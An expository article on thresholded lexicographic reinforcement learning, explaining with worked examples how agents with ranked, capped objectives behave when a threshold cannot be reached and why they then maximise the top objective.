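# Unattainable thresholds in thresholded lexicographic reinforcement learning

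## Ranked objectives and the level that counts as enough

Thresholded lexicographic reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software agents to pursue several objectives in a fixed order of importance. Every objective except the last has a threshold, a level above which further gains do not count. The agent works on the most important objective, called the top objective, until it reaches the threshold, then uses any remaining freedom of choice to pursue the next one. Tercan (2022), in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a car that must first bring the risk of a crash below an acceptable level, then follow the traffic rules, and only then consider its passengers' comfort.

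The scheme assumes that the car can get the risk that low. On black ice, with a lorry sliding towards it, the car may be unable to do so. Its designer would like to know in advance how it will behave then, which depends on how the agent compares outcomes and what it stores while it learns. Both build on ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward.

### Learning from one reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. Researchers call such a problem a Markov decision process, or MDP. Many tasks come in episodes, which begin in a starting state and end when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the destination of a journey. A policy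 $\pi$ is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state.

To score a policy one adds up the rewards it earns, usually giving less weight to those that come late. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 three steps away contributes 7.29. The return of a policy from state $s$ is the expected value of this sum:

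$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Bigr).$$

Most of what follows uses a closely related quantity, the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest such value that any policy can achieve. An agent with $Q^*$ could behave optimally without a model of its environment by taking the action with the highest value in every state.

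Q-learning, a method due to Christopher Watkins, estimates $Q^*$ from experience. The agent keeps a table of guesses, and after each step it moves one guess part of the way towards a better-informed figure:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the current guess moves toward the better-informed figure. Suppose the current guess is 4, the agent has just received a reward of 1, the best guess in the next state is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The better-informed figure is then $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, and the guess rises halfway toward it, to 4.75. In a finite problem, the guesses converge to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. To keep trying every action, the agent usually takes a random action with some small probability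 $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest current guess.

### Several rewards at once

With $K$ objectives, the reward is a list of $K$ numbers, one for each objective, and so is the return $V = (V_1, \dots, V_K)$. Two such lists cannot always be ranked. If one policy earns the returns $(12, 3)$ and another earns $(10.5, 8)$, the first is better on objective 1 and worse on objective 2, and the returns don't determine which objective matters more. One policy clearly beats another only if its return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Policies that no other policy beats in this sense are called Pareto-optimal, and there are often many of them. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller choosing between a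 fast, expensive trip and a slow, cheap one. The traveller must say more about their preferences between time and money before there is a single best policy.

Designers usually combine the objectives in a weighted sum, which gives a single number that ordinary Q-learning can maximize. To choose the weights, they must set exchange rates between quantities such as money, time and carbon emissions, which Tercan considers hard in most applications. A weighted sum also rules out some sensible compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose three policies have returns $(0, 10)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(10, 0)$, so that none is better than another on both objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the middle policy always scores 4, while at least one of the other two scores 5 or more, so the middle policy is never selected.

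Ranking the objectives avoids exchange rates altogether. The simplest ranking works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only between words with the same first letter. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, define this strict lexicographic order as follows. For two lists $u$ and $v$,

$$u >_{\text{lex}} v \iff \text{for some } k,\quad u_1 = v_1,\ \dots,\ u_{k-1} = v_{k-1}\ \text{ and }\ u_k > v_k.$$

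Lexicographic ordering compares two lists of objective values by the first entry in which they differ and ignores the later entries. Any gain on objective 1, however small, therefore outweighs any gain on objective 2.

No real-valued function can reproduce such an order when the returns range over a continuum. Suppose some function $f$ did. For each value $x$ of objective 1, $f(x, 0)$ would be less than $f(x, 1)$, and the gaps between them for different values of $x$ could not overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are more values of $x$ than fractions. This is one reason ranked objectives need their own learning methods.

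### Why designers add thresholds

Under the strict order, objective 2 affects the choice between two policies only when they tie exactly on objective 1, which hardly ever happens with real-valued returns. Tercan concludes that in most cases the strict order selects the same policy as optimising the top objective alone. For example, if a car can always reduce its crash risk by another millionth by driving more slowly, comfort will never affect how it drives.

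Tic-tac-toe is one exception. The result against best play can only be a win, a draw or a loss, so ties between policies are common, and it makes sense to seek the best result first and a quick finish second. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) used this task for their experiments in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They recognized that it was a special case, because lower-ranked objectives are useful only when the main objective has more than one best solution. For other tasks, they proposed creating ties by capping the main return at a level that counts as enough.

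Leibniz's ass, a relative of the better-known Buridan's ass, illustrates why an agent with more than one objective needs a sensible way to rank them. The ass is hungry and stands halfway between two plates of food. It wants to eat, but it also wants to keep both plates, and a thief may take one if it walks to the other. Because it has not ranked these two objectives, it stays where it is and starves.

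The formal version has twelve states, one for each combination of the ass's position (left plate, middle or right plate) and whether each plate is full or empty. The ass can stay, move left or move right. If it stays at a full plate, it eats the food and earns a food reward of 1. If it stays at an empty plate, new food may appear there. While it stays at either plate, any food on the other is unguarded and may disappear, which adds 1 to the count of thefts. From the middle it guards both plates, so neither can become empty.

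If food strictly came first, the ass would eat as much as it could, and thefts would matter only between policies with exactly equal food returns. Gábor and his co-authors proposed instead that the ass should eat enough to stay alive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. They state the requirement as an average amount of food per step and convert it to a discounted total by dividing by $1 - \gamma$. If the ass needs 0.2 plates per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the threshold on its food return is 20. Policies with food returns of 45 and 22 are then equally good on food, and the one that loses fewer plates is better. A policy with a food return of 18 ranks below both, even if it loses no plates. Standing guard in the middle forever, which killed the ass in the story, also ranks below both. They mention a weighted sum of food eaten and plates protected as another reasonable compromise,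 and decline to argue against it.

The general rule follows directly. Give each objective $i$ except the last a threshold $\tau_i$, and replace a list of returns $V$ by its clipped version

$$c(V) = \bigl(\min(V_1, \tau_1),\ \dots,\ \min(V_{K-1}, \tau_{K-1}),\ V_K\bigr).$$

The clipped order ranks $u$ above $v$ whenever $c(u) >_{\text{lex}} c(v)$. The last objective has no threshold, because there are no later objectives to improve once it reaches a sufficient level.

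Of the two policies with returns $(12, 3)$ and $(10.5, 8)$, the strict order picks $(12, 3)$, since 12 exceeds 10.5. With a threshold of 10 on objective 1, the clipped lists are $(10, 3)$ and $(10, 8)$. Objective 1 is now tied, so the clipped order picks $(10.5, 8)$, which is higher on objective 2. Clipping also finds the compromise that no weighted sum could find. With a threshold of 4 on objective 1, the returns $(0, 10)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(10, 0)$ become $(0, 10)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(4, 0)$, and the clipped order picks the middle policy.

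A threshold here is an absolute figure. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) compares it to having to arrive within 30 minutes, rather than at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. The second requirement is a slack, an allowed shortfall from the best achievable value. The threshold applies to the expected return, which is the average over many episodes. A policy that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has an expected return of 10, so it meets a threshold of 10 even though half of its episodes fall far short. Clipping each episode's return at 10 before averaging would give only 5. Ding and colleagues argue that averaging first suits a commuter, who can tolerate an occasional bad day, while clipping first suits a patient choosing a treatment, who will go through it once. The clipped order as defined here averages first.

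Ranking objectives with thresholds also differs from simply imposing constraints. Tercan and Prabhu observe that if an agent can meet all its thresholds together, their order does not affect which policy is best. The order matters when the agent cannot meet them all, because it determines which requirement to sacrifice.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the strict order instead of setting a threshold. They count it as an advantage that the designer need not know beforehand how much safety the environment allows. A designer who sets a threshold must know this or guess, and the guess may be higher than anything the agent can achieve.

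### Thresholded Q-learning

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea of optimising ranked criteria one after another to Waltz's "hierarchical optimization criteria", and credit the 1998 paper with bringing it to reinforcement learning. The family of methods that grew out of that paper is called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ), or thresholded Q-learning.

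The agent keeps a separate table of action values $Q_i$ for each objective and chooses its action by elimination. In state $s$ it starts with the set $A_0(s)$ of all available actions. For each objective $i$ from 1 to $K-1$ it then keeps only the actions whose clipped value is as high as any other still in play:

$$A_i(s) = \Bigl\{a \in A_{i-1}(s) : \min(Q_i(s,a), \tau_i) = \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s)} \min(Q_i(s,a'), \tau_i)\Bigr\}.$$

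From the actions that survive every round, it takes the one with the highest value on the last objective.

Here is one such choice for the car, with invented numbers and thresholds of 10 for safety and 5 for traffic rules.

| Action | Safety | Rules | Comfort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 12 | 3 | 1 | Out at rules: 3 is below 5, and other actions reach 5 |
| Keep lane | 10 | 6 | 2 | Survives both rounds, loses on comfort |
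| Change lane | 11 | 5 | 4 | Chosen |
| Speed up | 7 | 5 | 9 | Out at safety: 7 is below 10, and other actions reach 10 |

Speeding up would be by far the most comfortable action, but comfort counts only after safety and rules. Under the strict order, the car would brake hard because that action's safety value, 12, is the highest on the list.

If at least one remaining action reaches the threshold in a round of elimination, all the actions that reach it survive, and the next objective is used to choose among them. If none does, only the action with the highest clipped value survives, together with any that tie with it exactly. At least one action therefore always remains. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, writes the second case as a separate line of the rule, under which the agent maximises the top objective when no action meets its threshold.

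The rule compares the threshold with the value of continuing from the present state, which excludes rewards the agent has already collected in the episode.

The procedure must check actions one by one, so it suits problems with a limited set of actions. Continuous controls, such as steering angles, need a different approach, which partly motivates *LPPG-RL* (2025), a method that adjusts the policy directly. If every threshold is infinite, the procedure follows the strict order. Skalse and colleagues study a version of that case in which two values count as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance.

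Learning proceeds much as in ordinary Q-learning. The agent selects an action by elimination, or now and then at random, observes the next state and the list of rewards, and updates each table. The top objective uses the Q-learning formula unchanged. For a lower-ranked objective, the maximum over next actions should cover only those that the objectives above it would let through:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\bigr).$$

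The restriction matters because the agent will not be free to choose the best action for objective $i$ when it reaches $s'$. In the table above, a comfort estimate that looks ahead to this state should use 4, the comfort of changing lane, not 9, the comfort of speeding up. Gábor and his co-authors warned that taking a maximum over all actions here would be an error, but Dornheim points out that some later versions do so.

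The versions also differ in what they store. In the 1998 method the tables hold values that are already clipped. For every objective with a threshold, the target of the update is

$$\min\bigl(\tau_i,\ r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a')\bigr),$$

so no entry ever settles above $\tau_i$. Later versions store the full, unclipped values and apply the threshold only at the moment of choosing an action. Li and Czarnecki made this change for their driving agent, partly because clipping inside the update biases the estimates, and at the same time they replaced the fixed threshold with a slack. Dornheim keeps fixed thresholds and also stores full values.

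This choice affects what the agent stores. Suppose the threshold is 10 and two actions are worth 12 and 30 on the top objective. A clipped table records 10 for both. If the designer later raises the threshold to 20, an agent with a clipped table has to relearn which action is good enough, while an agent that stored the full values can look it up. This is true only for the top objective, because its full values do not depend on any threshold. The values of a lower-ranked objective depend on which actions the higher thresholds allow, so Dornheim's method includes those thresholds as inputs to the neural network that estimates these values.

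For the top objective, the two ways of storing values differ only where an update target exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is so high that no update target can reach it, in any state or under any random outcome, the minimum in the 1998 formula never takes effect, and both versions learn the same values.

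## What makes a threshold unattainable

In the most extreme case, no update target can reach the threshold in any state. Usually a threshold is unattainable only in a more limited sense. A self-driving car, for example, may be able to meet its safety threshold at the start of a trip but not after it hits a patch of ice. It may be able to meet either its safety threshold or its traffic-rule threshold, but not both. It may meet a threshold on average but miss it on many trips. It may also miss a threshold that it would meet with better training.

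### From the start and from the present state

The threshold $\tau_1$ on the top objective is globally unattainable if no policy reaches it from the starting state $s_0$:

$$\max_\pi V_1^\pi(s_0) < \tau_1.$$

For example, a delivery robot that earns a reward of 1 per parcel and has enough battery for eight parcels cannot reach a threshold of 10. If the same inequality holds with the current state $s$ in place of $s_0$, the threshold is locally unattainable, meaning that no way of continuing from $s$ reaches it. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the same idea for safety limits and defines infeasible states as those unsafe under every policy.

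Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the robot's first move, which earns nothing, takes it to either an open road or a flooded one. Ignoring discounting, the best return is 14 from the open road and 4 from the flooded one. If the robot reaches the open road with probability 0.8, the best return from the start is $0.8 \times 14 + 0.2 \times 4 = 12$. The threshold is then attainable at the start but unattainable once the robot reaches the flooded road. Now suppose the two roads are equally likely and the best return from the open road is only 12. The best return from the start falls to 8, so the threshold is globally unattainable, but it is still attainable once the robot reaches the open road.

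Constrained reinforcement learning usually checks a requirement only from the starting state. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this can be too weak, because low costs early on can offset high costs later, and good episodes can offset bad ones. They instead limit the expected future cost after every history that can occur. For example, a robot that has entered a narrow passage near people should keep its future collision risk acceptable from there, even if the journey looked safe at the start. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly warns that a policy that satisfies its constraints from one state may not satisfy them from the states that follow.

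Thresholded Q-learning uses the local test, and Li and Czarnecki call $\tau_i$ a local threshold. On the flooded road, therefore, no action the robot can take meets the threshold, even if its policy does when measured from the start. A state late in an episode can also fail this test because the agent has already collected most of the reward.

### Several thresholds at once

Suppose the car has a threshold of 10 for safety and 5 for traffic rules, with comfort last. It comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road and has two possible policies. Crossing the solid line to leave more room returns 12 on safety and 3 on rules. Staying in lane returns 8 on safety and 6 on rules. The car can meet either threshold alone but not both, so they are jointly unattainable.

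Choosing between the policies at random does not help. To average 10 on safety, the car must cross the line at least half the time, and to average 5 on rules it must do so at most a third of the time. But if the threshold for rules were 4.5, choosing a policy by coin toss before each trip would meet both thresholds exactly, though neither policy alone would meet both. Whether both thresholds are attainable together can therefore depend on whether the agent is allowed to randomise. Apart from exploratory moves, thresholded Q-learning normally settles on one action in each state.

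When an agent cannot meet all its thresholds, its main task, according to Tercan and Prabhu, is to find the largest $k$ such that it can meet the $k$ most important ones together. In the original example $k$ is 1, so the car crosses the line and falls short on rules. Under the clipped order, every policy that reaches the top threshold ranks above every policy that does not, so the top threshold fails only if it is unattainable by itself, regardless of any conflict with lower-ranked thresholds.

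Without a ranking, the designer needs another way to decide which requirement to relax. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers requirements that no policy can satisfy. Its algorithm does not converge to a solution in this case, but the change from one step to the next converges to the smallest shift that would make the requirements achievable. The designer can use this shift to see in which direction to relax them. It is smallest in a geometric sense, however, and may not match the designer's priorities.

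### On average and in each episode

Let $G$ be the discounted total that the agent earns on the top objective in one episode. Average satisfaction means $\mathbb{E}(G) \ge \tau_1$, the condition the clipped order uses. Per-episode satisfaction means $G \ge \tau_1$ in every episode or, in a weaker version, with at least a stated probability.

Take a threshold of 10 and two policies:

| Policy | Return in an episode | Average | Episodes that reach 10 |
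|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 30 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 12 | 40% |
| Cautious | 12 with probability 0.7, otherwise 2 | 9 | 70% |

The gambling policy meets the threshold on average, although it misses it in most episodes. The cautious policy exceeds the threshold in seven out of ten episodes, but its average falls short. If the cautious policy were the only one available, the threshold would count as unattainable under the clipped order.

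A policy that reaches the threshold in every episode also reaches it on average, so a threshold that is unattainable on average is also unattainable in every episode. However, some thresholds that no policy can reach in every episode are still attainable on average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a limit that must hold with probability 1 as a separate and stricter problem. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with a suitable cost, a limit on expected cost also limits the probability of leaving a safe set of states, but that the two kinds of limit are still not equivalent.

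An example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting it on average. Each time the agent goes left, it earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Once it goes right, it does no more damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If only the average must stay at or below 5, the paper's optimal policy is to go left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies average 5 units of damage and 5 of reward, but the random one exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes.

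The policy with the best average may also not be the most likely to reach a given level. *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning* (McMillen, 2006) illustrates this with a simple model of robot soccer. A balanced team has a 5% chance of scoring and a 5% chance of conceding at each step. An offensive team has a 25% chance of scoring but a 50% chance of conceding, so it falls behind by an average of 0.25 goals per step. But if it is one goal behind with one step left, the offensive team has a 25% chance of drawing level, compared with 5% for the balanced team.

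To handle such cases, McMillen adds the time remaining and the score so far to the state. The agent receives a single reward at the end, which is positive if the total has reached the target and negative otherwise. Maximising the average of this reward maximises the chance of reaching the target. A similar reward works with thresholds. If the highest-priority reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its average is the probability of success. With such a reward, a threshold of 0.88, which Ding and colleagues use in their Space Traders task, requires success in at least 88% of episodes.

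### Reachable, but not by this agent

An agent can also miss a threshold that some policy would reach, because it has not learned that policy. McMillen tested this on a row of 20 squares. The agent starts at the right-hand end, near several squares that give a reward of 1/2 per step, while the square at the far left gives 1. It has 1,000 steps in which to both learn and collect reward. An agent that knew the layout could go straight to the far left and collect about 980, well above the target of 500. An agent that explored until it judged its policy good enough for that target reached 500 in 38% of trials. The best of the standard agents, which explored on a fixed schedule, reached it in about 11%.

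For safety constraints, *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the states from which a particular policy is safe with those from which at least one policy is safe. The first set is always a subset of the second, and more training may close the gap between them.

A threshold can be unattainable because the agent cannot represent a policy that would reach it. Suppose two equally common junctions look identical to the agent's neural network. At one, turning left returns 12 and turning right returns 4, and at the other the returns are reversed. The best policy earns 12, but this agent must behave the same way at both junctions, so it averages 8. It cannot reach a threshold of 10, however long it trains.

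A threshold can also be unattainable because the policy has no memory. In an example by Gan and Mandal, the agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and then moves to $s_3$. There, action $b$ gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action $a$ gives neither. The cost limit is 0 after a start in $s_1$ and 1 after a start in $s_2$. A policy that depends only on the current state must always choose $a$ and earn nothing, since choosing $b$ even occasionally would break the limit for $s_1$. A policy that also uses the starting state can choose $b$ only after a start in $s_2$ and earn $\gamma/2$ on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that is 0.45, so a reward threshold of 0.4 is attainable only with memory.

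Finally, an agent may find a good enough policy but misjudge its value. If the threshold is 10, estimation errors of 0.4 can make the agent reject an action worth 10.2 and accept one worth 9.8. Errors this small do little harm in ordinary Q-learning, because the agent confuses only actions of nearly equal value. Ding and colleagues point out that with a threshold, the two actions may have very different returns on the other objectives. They expect the problem to be worse with neural networks, which add approximation errors.

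### How discounting lowers the ceiling

Some thresholds are unattainable only because the designer stated them in the wrong units. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per step over 100 steps. A designer who wants 90% of the maximum might set the threshold at 90. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, even a perfect agent has a return of only

$$\sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 63.4.$$

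The threshold is now globally unattainable, even though the task is no harder. In general, if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the return over $H$ steps cannot exceed $r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, and with no time limit it cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, give the same bounds for costs. They stress that a limit must be on the same scale as the return, but observe that many safety tasks state the limit as an undiscounted episode total.

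Discounting makes total costs and total positive rewards smaller. If a limit set for undiscounted totals is applied to discounted ones, a lower limit on positive rewards becomes harder to meet and may become impossible, while an upper limit on costs becomes too easy to meet.

One remedy is to state the requirement per step and multiply it by the sum of the discount weights. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) does this for a minimum reward per step, and Gábor and colleagues did the same for the ass's food. In the 100-step example, the converted threshold is $0.9 \times 63.4 \approx 57.1$. The conversion is only approximate when rewards arrive unevenly. An agent that earns 1 on 90 of the steps and nothing on the other 10 has a discounted return of 59.5 if the unrewarded steps come last, which meets the threshold, but 53.8 if they come first, which does not.

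When the reward is zero until the episode ends, whether a threshold is attainable depends on how far away the end is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain reward of 1 on the twentieth step is worth $0.99^{19} \approx 0.83$ at the start, which is below a threshold of 0.9, but it meets the threshold once it is at most ten steps ahead. Tercan and Prabhu note in their analysis of a maze that if the threshold equals the full reward, only an action that ends the episode successfully can reach it.

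Designers can easily make such mistakes because the right threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. *LPPG-RL* criticises earlier policy-based methods because their users need prior knowledge of that scale and have to tune the thresholds repeatedly.

### Three actions that all fall short

A small test case leaves out most of these complications. The agent has the exact returns for three actions and chooses one, which ends the episode. The threshold on the top objective is 0.90.

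| Action | Top objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 |
| B | 0.80 | 2 |
| C | 0.79 | 9 |

No action reaches the threshold, and no random mixture of them can either. Different responses to this situation will choose different actions.

Judging those responses involves the normative question of what the designer's stated preference implies when no action meets the threshold. The answer depends on what the designer meant by 0.90. If it was a strict constraint, no action is acceptable and the problem has no solution. If it was a cap in the clipped order, it only limits how much credit an action can earn, and the order still ranks all three actions. The designer may also have had another rule in mind for near misses without writing it down.

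How a learner responds to an unattainable threshold is a separate, algorithmic question. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an agent, designed by Neufeld, that estimates the reward and the number of norm violations each action will lead to. Like Dornheim's rule, the agent's selection procedure falls back on the highest-valued actions when none reaches the threshold. Without this fallback the agent would have no actions to choose from, so whoever writes the code has to decide what happens in this case, even if the designer never considered it. Whether the agent uses the fallback also depends on its estimates. If it wrongly estimated one of the three actions at 0.91 on the top objective, it would treat the threshold as reached and not use the fallback.

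## Maximising the top objective when its threshold is out of reach

When no policy reaches the threshold on the top objective, the clipped order ranks policies by how close they come to it, and the lower-ranked objectives only break exact ties. This follows from the definition, without an extra rule for failure. In the test case, the order ranks B, which earns 0.80 on the top objective, above C, which earns 0.79 but is far better on the second. It is less clear whether a designer would want that choice.

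### Why the cap stops mattering

Suppose that $V_1^\pi < \tau_1$ for every policy $\pi$. The smaller of the two numbers is then always the return itself:

$$\min(V_1^\pi, \tau_1) = V_1^\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

When no policy can reach the first threshold, clipping leaves every policy's first return $V_1$ unchanged. With two objectives, the second has no threshold, so $c(V^\pi) = V^\pi$ for every policy and the clipped order is the strict lexicographic order. The best policy therefore has the highest $V_1$.

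With three or more objectives, the two orders coincide fully only if the thresholds on the later objectives are also out of reach, since otherwise those thresholds may cap some returns. But the later entries only break exact ties on the first, so the agent maximises the top objective either way.

The same reasoning applies to a single decision, with $Q_1$ in place of $V_1$. Li and Czarnecki's definition of the elimination rule covers this case without a separate clause.

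Versions that have a separate clause can treat ties differently. Suppose the test case had a fourth action, D, with returns of 0.80 and 5. It ties with B on the top objective and beats it on the second, so the clipped order picks D. The selection procedure that Alcaraz gives for Neufeld's agent also picks D, because it passes all tied actions on to the next objective. The rule in Dornheim takes an action with the highest value on the top objective, so it could pick either B or D. Dornheim sets exact ties aside in a footnote, arguing that they rarely occur when a neural network estimates the values.

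### Lowering the threshold to the best achievable value

A designer who discovers that 0.90 is out of reach might lower the threshold to the best value the agent can achieve, $M = \max_\pi V_1^\pi$. No return exceeds $M$, so $\min(V_1^\pi, M) = V_1^\pi$ for every policy, just as with the original threshold. The clipped lists are the same, so the policies are ranked the same way. Lowering the threshold to $M$ is therefore equivalent to maximising the top objective, provided the designer knows $M$ exactly.

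A designer who has only an estimate of $M$ can safely overestimate it, because a cap above every return has no effect. If the estimate is too low by $e$, all policies with a top return between $M - e$ and $M$ tie on the top objective, and the choice among them depends on the second objective. This has the same effect as an unintended slack of $e$. In the test case, where $M$ is 0.80, an estimate of 0.85 still leads to B. So does 0.795, because no other action has a top return that close to the maximum. An estimate of 0.78 leads to C, and one of 0.60 leads to A.

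None of this arises if the agent takes the cap from its own current value estimates. Clipping at the highest estimate changes nothing, because no estimate exceeds it, so the agent maximises its estimates, including any errors in them. The two responses differ when the estimate of $M$ comes from another source, such as an earlier training run. That estimate is likely to be too low, which is the harmful direction, because the policy from the earlier run can at best achieve $M$ and usually falls somewhat short. A designer who wants the agent to maximise should therefore choose a figure that is certainly too high, such as the upper bound given by the largest possible reward and the discount factor, which requires no training.

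### The test case as the threshold rises

With exact values, the choice among A, B and C depends on the threshold as follows.

| Threshold | Action | Top objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.60 | A | 0.60 | 10 |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.79 | C | 0.79 | 9 |
| Above 0.79 | B | 0.80 | 2 |

When the threshold is at most 0.60, all three actions reach it, so the second objective decides and A is chosen. Above 0.60 and up to 0.79, only B and C reach it, and C is chosen because it scores 9 on the second objective and B scores 2. Above 0.79, only B can reach the threshold. Above 0.80, no action can, and B is still chosen because it comes closest.

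The agent's behaviour changes at a threshold of 0.79, which is still attainable, and does not change again at 0.80, where the threshold becomes unattainable. Thresholds of 0.795, 0.90 and 50 all produce B, so an observer could not tell whether the agent had met its threshold or missed it by a wide margin.

Moving from A to C raises the top objective by 0.19 and lowers the second by 1 unit. Moving from C to B raises the top objective by 0.01 and lowers the second by 7 units. Per unit gained on the top objective, moving from C to B reduces the second objective by about 133 times as much as moving from A to C.

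With two objectives, raising the threshold never lowers the return on the top objective, apart from ties. If the old choice still meets the new threshold, it remains the best of the fewer choices that qualify. If it doesn't, the new choice has a higher return on the top objective. The return on the second objective never improves.

An agent that can randomise has intermediate options. At a threshold of 0.795, tossing a fair coin between B and C gives average returns of 0.795 and 5.5, which ranks above B alone in the clipped order. At thresholds of 0.80 or higher, randomising no longer helps, because any mixture that includes A or C has a lower return than B on the top objective.

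### When there are more than two objectives

The car from the first section had four actions, with these values for safety, rules and comfort: braking hard (12, 3, 1), keeping lane (10, 6, 2), changing lane (11, 5, 4) and speeding up (7, 5, 9). The action it chooses depends on the two thresholds.

| Safety threshold | Rules threshold | Action | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Change lane | Both |
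| 10 | 7 | Keep lane | Safety only |
| 11 | 7 | Change lane | Safety only |
| 13 | 5 | Brake hard | Neither |

In the last row, no action meets the safety threshold, so the car brakes hard, the action with the highest safety value (12). Braking hard is also the only one of the four actions that misses the rules threshold. Once the first threshold is out of reach, objectives 2 to $K$ and their thresholds have no influence unless two actions tie exactly. The car therefore misses the rules threshold to gain one point of safety over changing lane, which would have met it.

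In the second row, the car can meet the safety threshold but not the one for rules. Braking, keeping lane and changing lane are all safe enough, so they tie on safety. The car maximises only the first objective whose threshold it cannot meet, so it picks the action with the best value for rules. It now ignores comfort, where changing lane would have been better. It also accepts a safety value of 10 when 12 was available, because 10 meets the threshold.

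The reduction proof covers this case too if one applies it only to the policies that meet the first threshold. The best achievable value on the second objective is then

$$M_2 = \max\{V_2^\pi : V_1^\pi \ge \tau_1\},$$

and if $M_2 < \tau_2$, the clipped order maximises $V_2$ within that group. $M_2$ depends on the first threshold. With a safety threshold of 10, the best value for rules is 6. With 11, keeping lane is no longer safe enough and the best value falls to 5, which is why the third row of the table differs from the second. A designer who overlooks this and lowers the rules threshold to 6, the best value over all four actions, does no damage. The figure is too high for the remaining actions, and a threshold that is too high still makes the car maximise.

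Dornheim's rule has the same structure. Counting from the top, it finds the largest number of thresholds that a single action meets, then maximises the next objective among the actions that meet them. For whole policies, Tercan and Prabhu suggest finding that number by solving a series of constrained problems, adding one requirement at a time until no policy satisfies them all. They note that a binary search would also work. This is valid because adding a requirement can never make an impossible set possible. The search only identifies the first threshold that can't be met together with those above it. To follow the clipped order, the agent must then get as close to that threshold as it can.

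### The case for maximising

The main argument for maximising the top objective is that the designer has already asked for it, and an agent that did anything else would be replacing the designer's ranking with its own. Under the clipped order, any improvement on the top objective below the threshold outweighs any change in the objectives beneath it. If the threshold is unattainable, every policy lies below it, so this preference applies to every comparison the agent has to make.

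It also gives an answer where stricter readings of the threshold give none. One example is *Space Traders*, a small task that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley devised in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A spaceship must deliver cargo to another planet and return with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a direct route where pirates stop one ship in ten, or a teleporter that is instantaneous but fails 15% of the time. The top objective is to maximise the probability of completing the trip, and the second is to minimise travel time. In their analysis, Vamplew and his co-authors assume that a policy's value is its negative travel time if its success probability exceeds 0.88, and minus infinity otherwise.

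Several policies in the original task pass that test. If the safe route closed, four would remain, and none of them would pass.

| Way out | Way back | Probability of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.61 |
| Direct | Teleporter | 0.765 | 5.5 |
| Teleporter | Direct | 0.765 | 6.715 |
| Teleporter | Teleporter | 0.7225 | 0 |

If every failure has a value of minus infinity, the agent has no reason to prefer any of the four policies. The clipped order ranks all four. The policy that takes the direct route both ways comes first because it has the best chance of success. The two policies that use the teleporter once have exactly the same chance of success, so the faster one ranks higher.

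Lexicographic methods in classical optimisation have a similar gap. They solve one problem per objective, in order of importance, while preserving the best results already found for earlier objectives. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) describes this procedure as halting without a solution if any of the problems is infeasible or unbounded. In the test case, the procedure would halt at the first problem if 0.90 were a strict constraint, but not if it were a cap.

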